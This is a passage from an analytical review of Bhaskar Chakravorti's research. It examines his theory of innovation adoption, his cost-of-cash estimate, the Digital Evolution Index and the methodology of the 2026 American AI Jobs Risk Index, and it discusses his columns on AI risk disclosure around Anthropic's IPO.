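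### How far the cases support the theory

Chakravorti chose his own cases and knew how most of them had ended. Such cases can show that a mechanism is possible and make it easier to recognise, but they can't show how common it is. If eight of ten successful products had won over a hub before they took off, that would support his advice only if a smaller share of failed products had done the same.

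Some of the book's cases also have simpler explanations. One case is the slow adoption of electricity in factories, where owners had to redesign the shop floor or even tear down buildings. An owner faces that cost whatever other factories do. Hall (2003), in a review of research on the spread of innovations, notes that products also improve as they spread, because people learn about them by using them in different settings. Customers who hold back at first may therefore do so because the early version is inferior, not because they are waiting for others to adopt it.

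A better test would take a set of products without first selecting those that fit. The management scholars Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor came closer in a later study, which Kapoor discusses in Knowledge@Wharton's *Why the Best Technology Isn't Always the Winner*. They asked why some technologies replace others quickly and some slowly, and looked at the surrounding suppliers and complementary products as well as the technologies themselves. They compared ten transitions in the equipment that prints circuits on chips. This single-industry sample is narrow, but it includes both fast and slow changes.

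Chakravorti's theory could be tested by counting, before each launch, the players who would have to change together, and predicting that products with more of them will spread more slowly. In the ten-person example the prediction is exact, because four people must move before the rest follow. In a real market nobody knows how much each user is worth to the others, so a strategist can explain almost any result afterwards by saying the threshold was higher or lower than it seemed.

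Chakravorti doubted that the network computer would succeed in its pure form, but said that many aspects of the idea were already happening and that such innovations tend to arrive in "a completely different incarnation". His doubt about the pure form could have turned out to be wrong, but the claim about a different incarnation is so flexible that almost any later device connected to a server would count as evidence for it.

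E-books are a slightly harder test of the theory, because a reader applied it to them before the outcome was known. In the longest Desertcart review, which first appeared in July 2005, the reviewer recalls forecasts from 2000 that American sales of e-books and reading devices would reach between $251 million and $2.3 billion within five years. Most estimates put e-book sales in 2004 at $15 million or less. Publishers were waiting for readers, who were themselves waiting for books, as the theory would suggest. The reviewer identified Amazon as one of the hubs, because e-books would let it sell more titles without more warehouses. Amazon launched the Kindle in 2007, and e-books soon became a large business. This is one success for the method, though the reviewer also named Microsoft, Adobe and AOL Time Warner as hubs and did not predict which of them would act.

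The theory does not apply to many innovations, because they are useful even to a lone user. A painkiller relieves pain however many other people take it, and a better kettle boils water even if nobody else owns one. If such a product spreads slowly, the more likely reasons are that it is expensive, flawed or little known. Chakravorti's method may still help where doctors, insurers and regulators all have to approve the painkiller, but the need for approval affects the drug's sales rather than its value to the patient.

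## Measuring cash, digital economies and AI's effect on jobs

At the Fletcher School, Chakravorti moved from studying cases he had chosen himself to measuring whole economies. He estimated what cash costs the people who use it, scored countries on how digital they are, and in 2026 projected how many American jobs AI might eliminate. Each result depends on a few assumptions, some of which affect it more than the data do.

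### The cost of cash

In *The Cost of Cash in the United States* (2013), Chakravorti and his colleague Benjamin Mazzotta estimated that using cash costs the country about $200 billion a year. They combined a survey of how consumers get and use cash with existing data on businesses and taxes. Consumers bore $43 billion of the total, mainly in time and fees, and businesses bore $55 billion, mainly through theft. The government lost $101 billion in tax on unreported cash income.

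About half of the "cost" is unpaid tax, which is a different kind of loss from wasted time. When a builder hides a cash payment and avoids $200 in tax, the Treasury loses $200 but the builder gains it, whereas nobody gains from an hour spent looking for a cash machine. The estimate also doesn't measure what the country would save by giving up cash, because other ways of paying have costs too. A shop that stopped taking cash would lose less to thieves but pay more in card fees.

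Mastercard, one of the Institute's funders, also supported his Digital Evolution Index, as he and his co-authors disclosed when they wrote about it in *Harvard Business Review*. He has also been a senior adviser to Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth. These ties are a good reason to check the assumptions, but there is no evidence that Mastercard influenced the results.

In November 2016 India cancelled its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, about 86% of its currency by value, to expose untaxed wealth. A month later Chakravorti criticised the policy in a *Harvard Business Review* column, "India's Botched War on Cash", arguing that the government had withdrawn the notes before most people had a workable alternative, and that the poor suffered most. Defenders of the policy, such as the economist Jagdish Bhagwati, replied to critics that the government could still tax hidden money once people deposited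 it. In *Cash and the Economy* (2020), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared districts that received new notes sooner and later. They estimated that the shortage cut growth in economic activity by at least two percentage points in the last quarter of 2016, and that the effect faded over the following months. Their findings support Chakravorti's criticism of how India carried out the policy, but do not settle whether the country gained in the long run.

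### Scoring digital economies

Digital Planet dates from about 2014, when Chakravorti and his colleagues used the name for a report containing the first Digital Evolution Index, which covered 50 countries. The programme now also studies AI's effect on jobs, the harms AI causes, and "small AI", meaning cheap tools for problems such as crop disease.

The index is a composite index, a single score made by weighting and adding many separate indicators. It groups them under four drivers:

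- supply, such as internet access and payment systems
- demand, meaning whether people can and want to use digital services
- institutions, such as laws and government support
- innovation, including talent and finance for new companies

Changing the weights can change which country ranks first. Suppose country A scores 90 for supply and 50 for innovation, while country B scores 70 and 74. With equal weights, B leads 72 to 70. If supply counts for 60%, A leads 74 to 71.6. A difference of a few places between two countries therefore means little unless it holds under other reasonable weights.

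The index also measures a country's present level and its rate of change separately. "Stand Out" economies are highly digital and still advancing quickly, while "Stall Out" economies are highly digital but slowing. "Break Out" economies start from a low level but are rising fast, and "Watch Out" economies are low on both measures. This separates countries that a single ranking would put side by side, but rates of change can mislead when countries start from different levels. A country that goes from 20 to 30 has grown by 50%, while one that goes from 80 to 92 has grown by only 15% despite gaining more points.

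The 2026 edition scores 125 economies on 185 indicators, according to Chakravorti's *The short seller's argument nobody on the coming mega IPO roadshow wants* (2026). The edition puts 51 economies in the Break Out group, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Vietnam. The Watch Out economies are mostly in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

Chakravorti used these results to argue that investors in AI companies were missing the larger opportunity, which lies in unmet needs. The leading labs, he wrote, build for the richest 15% of the market. In the Break Out economies, hundreds of millions of people have a record of mobile payments but cannot get formal credit, and AI could be used to predict from those records who is likely to repay. He also cited an estimate that detecting crop disease with AI could be worth $6.1 billion to 14 million small farmers in seven African countries.

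That is about $436 per farmer, which could matter a great deal to a poor household. The figure does not show how much of that money a company could collect or what it would cost to reach each farm. The index can show where digital services are spreading, but investors also need figures on prices and profits.

### From AI use to projected job losses

Digital Planet published the American AI Jobs Risk Index in March 2026, with funding from the Heising-Simons Foundation and Omidyar Network. The index covers 784 occupations and 530 metropolitan and other areas, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*. The main report, Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), projects that AI will put 9.3 million of 151 million jobs at risk over two to five years. The figure ranges from 2.7 million if adoption is slower to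 19.5 million if it is faster.

The team calculated exposure and job loss separately. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with, and a high score does not mean that the job will disappear. To measure exposure, the team combined three earlier sets of ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, how well machine learning suits the task, and how far AI has advanced in the abilities the job needs.

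The weights on these ratings, 0.75, 0.59 and 0.30, come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for the pattern several measures share. Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk* sets out the method and calls it objective, but it gives more weight to measures that move together, whether or not they are accurate.

The job-loss projection starts from how people use AI rather than from this score. The team matched 2025 data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation. For Claude, it counted the conversations in which people handed over a task instead of working through it with the model. It then compared AI use for each kind of work with how often Americans do that work.

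This shows which activities people automate most, but not how much of each activity AI already does. The team assumed that AI does 25% of the most automated activities and scaled the rest to match. It then moved every task forward along the same S-shaped curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. In the main scenario, a task that is 1% automated today reaches 60%, and one that is 10% automated reaches 94%.

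Small errors at the start therefore grow large. If the true figure for the first task is 0.5% instead of 1%, the same curve takes it to 43% instead of 60%. The method also has no fixed way to convert distance along the curve into years. The "two to five years" in the headline is a judgement added to the model, so it deserves less confidence than the ranking of occupations.

The team then removed the automated share of each job and examined the remaining tasks. A job with fewer tasks needs fewer workers, but the effect on employment also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Automating the simple ones leaves a job that demands more expertise and that fewer people qualify for, while automating the difficult ones lets more people do the job. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson had measured how such changes affected employment in recent decades, and the team applied their results to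 AI. On average, each extra percentage point of automation reduces employment by 0.75 points. In an occupation of 1,000 people, 40 points more automation would eliminate about 300 jobs.

This step assumes that employers will respond to AI much as they responded to earlier technologies. That is a reasonable starting point, but the report also argues that AI differs from earlier automation because it affects highly paid office work. If so, employers may respond differently this time, and job losses could be larger or smaller than projected.

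Finally, the team lowered its projected losses for physical jobs, because chatbot data can make these jobs look easier to automate than they are. The published formula for this seems to contain a mistake. It takes a physical activity rating from 1 to 5, subtracts 1 and divides by 5, which gives a scale from 0 to 0.8 instead of the intended 0 to 1. A job therefore needs a rating above 4.75 for full protection, rather than above 4. If the team used the formula as published, the projected losses are somewhat too high.

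### Who would be affected

The occupations with the highest projected losses are writers and authors, at 57%, followed by computer programmers and web and digital interface designers, both at 55%. By industry, projected losses range from 18.3% in information to 0.6% in accommodation and food services. Among metropolitan areas, San Jose, in Silicon Valley, has the highest share of jobs at risk, at 9.9%. Chakravorti calls such places the "Wired Belt", after the Rust Belt of declining factory towns.

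The jobs at risk pay a total of $757 billion a year, or about $81,000 each. The average across all the jobs in the study is about $67,000, so the projected losses fall mostly on people who earn more than average. The $757 billion is not a forecast of how much income households will lose, because people who lose these jobs may find others. Someone who loses an $81,000 job and finds another at $60,000 loses $21,000 a year, plus the pay they missed while looking.

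The figures are less reliable on who would lose out within each industry. Digital Planet reports that 16.5% of jobs but only 14.6% of income are at risk in finance and insurance, and concludes that the losses fall mainly on lower-paid staff. However, the team used median pay to calculate lost income and, where available, mean pay to calculate total income. The mean is usually higher, because a few large salaries pull it up. If everyone in an industry had the same occupation, with a median salary of $80,000 and a mean of $90,000, and 10% of the jobs were lost, this method would show an income loss of only 8.9%, even if the losses fell evenly across pay levels. That ratio of income loss to job loss, 0.89, is close to the one reported for finance.

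The report also finds that jobs in which AI helps workers most tend to have the highest projected losses. It attributes this to companies needing fewer people to produce the same amount when their staff work faster. That can happen, but customers may also buy more of the work if it becomes cheaper. Both measures also draw on data about how people use Claude, so occupations that use it heavily can score high on both. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that helping workers leads to replacing them.

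### Comparing the projection with the labour market

So far, economists have found clearer effects on pay than on the number of jobs. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by the investment firm Apollo of 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the occupations that used AI most than in those that used it least, with no significant change in employment. The slowdown was largest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, at 10.7 points, and was not significant for the highest-paid quarter. The exact figures are uncertain because only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed to AI.

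These results do not refute the Index, since the data end before the period it covers. But they suggest that counting lost jobs can miss much of the harm. Similarly, research from IESE Business School found that companies exposed to AI cut starting pay most for junior staff and hired fewer juniors relative to mid-level employees. An occupation can keep the same number of workers for years while becoming much harder to enter.

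Lichtenberg also describes a study that casts doubt on predicting AI use from job titles. Researchers surveyed nearly 14,000 workers and found that standard exposure scores explained only about half of the differences in use between occupations. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. Digital Planet improves on such scores by using real conversations, but it still applies one curve to every task, including those where rules or caution may limit AI use.

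The largest omission is new jobs. Search Engine Journal's *New AI Jobs Index Ranks 784 Occupations By Loss Risk* points out that the figures are projections, not layoffs, and that they leave out job creation, regulation, unions and occupational licensing. Digital Planet says it left out job creation because good data are lacking, and describes its results as "a structured view of plausible futures, not a forecast". In its first takeaway, it more boldly tells readers not to believe that AI will simply move people to higher-value work, but its model cannot test that claim because it excludes new jobs.

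Chakravorti's public statements also go further than the caveats. When the Index came out, he said the question was "no longer whether AI will displace significant numbers of workers" but where and how fast. In a later CNBC interview, summarised by Digital Planet (2026), he described the growth in American jobs as the "eye of the hurricane". According to the report, the effects may be slow at first and sharper later, once companies have reorganised. He had made a similar argument about other innovations in *The Slow Pace of Fast Change*. He may be right, but by this reasoning a year with few job losses is not evidence against him. A dated forecast for particular occupations would be easier to check.

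Maryland's AI Economic Impact Tracker already draws on the Index, according to Digital Planet. For a state, the ranking of occupations and places is probably more useful than the national total, because officials can use it to decide where to watch for falling pay or hiring.

### His 2026 columns on AI

Chakravorti's columns cover politics and regulation as well as jobs. In the *Financial Times*, he argued that white-collar workers in the Wired Belt could lead the next political revolt, and in *Foreign Policy* he put a high probability on an AI "doomsday". According to Digital Planet's summary (2026), he argued in the *Foreign Policy* column that dangers from military use, job cuts and unstable markets are converging. Of these dangers, the Jobs Risk Index is relevant only to job cuts, and it does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

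Chakravorti has become more sceptical about retraining. The March report recommended it to governments and employers, but he later told CNBC that traditional upskilling cannot keep up with AI. In *Foreign Policy*, he proposed training people before AI reaches their jobs and sharing the gains through an "AI dividend". In *Fortune*, he suggested a "Messi Test" for identifying safer work. Named after the footballer, it favours jobs that depend on unwritten know-how, improvisation, human presence or trust. The Index does not measure these qualities directly, so the test could identify jobs that the Index wrongly rates as vulnerable.

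He also wants companies to answer for their effects on local communities, a demand in line with growing opposition to data centres. Digital Planet links this opposition to energy use and the economic impact on nearby residents. In polls cited by Lichtenberg, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, and about 60% said such projects cost more than they give back. These polls measure beliefs about costs, which may differ from what a data centre adds to people's bills.

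In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti notes that Anthropic devoted about 30% of its share prospectus to risks, but described them as possible harms to the company. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm its products could do to everyone else. It would have to include, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

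His evidence comes from the Register of AI Risks & Remedies, 103 entries he assembled with the charity Oxfam. Each entry records how severe the risk is, who was harmed and whether a remedy is ready. His examples are a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing material. An investor's list of risks can leave out such cases. But he does not link any of them to Anthropic's products, and a company can report in detail only on harms it has some part in. Like the business cases in his book, the collection also cannot be used to estimate how common each harm is.

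Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti's statement could build on that duty. But a company that admits more than its rivals may also face more lawsuits, and Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about risk could be used against it in court. Each company is therefore better off saying little, even if all would accept a common rule. This supports the mandatory disclosure he called for on CNBC more than it supports a voluntary statement by one company.

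Disclosure alone may not change what investors do, either. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, less than three weeks after the column. It raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).
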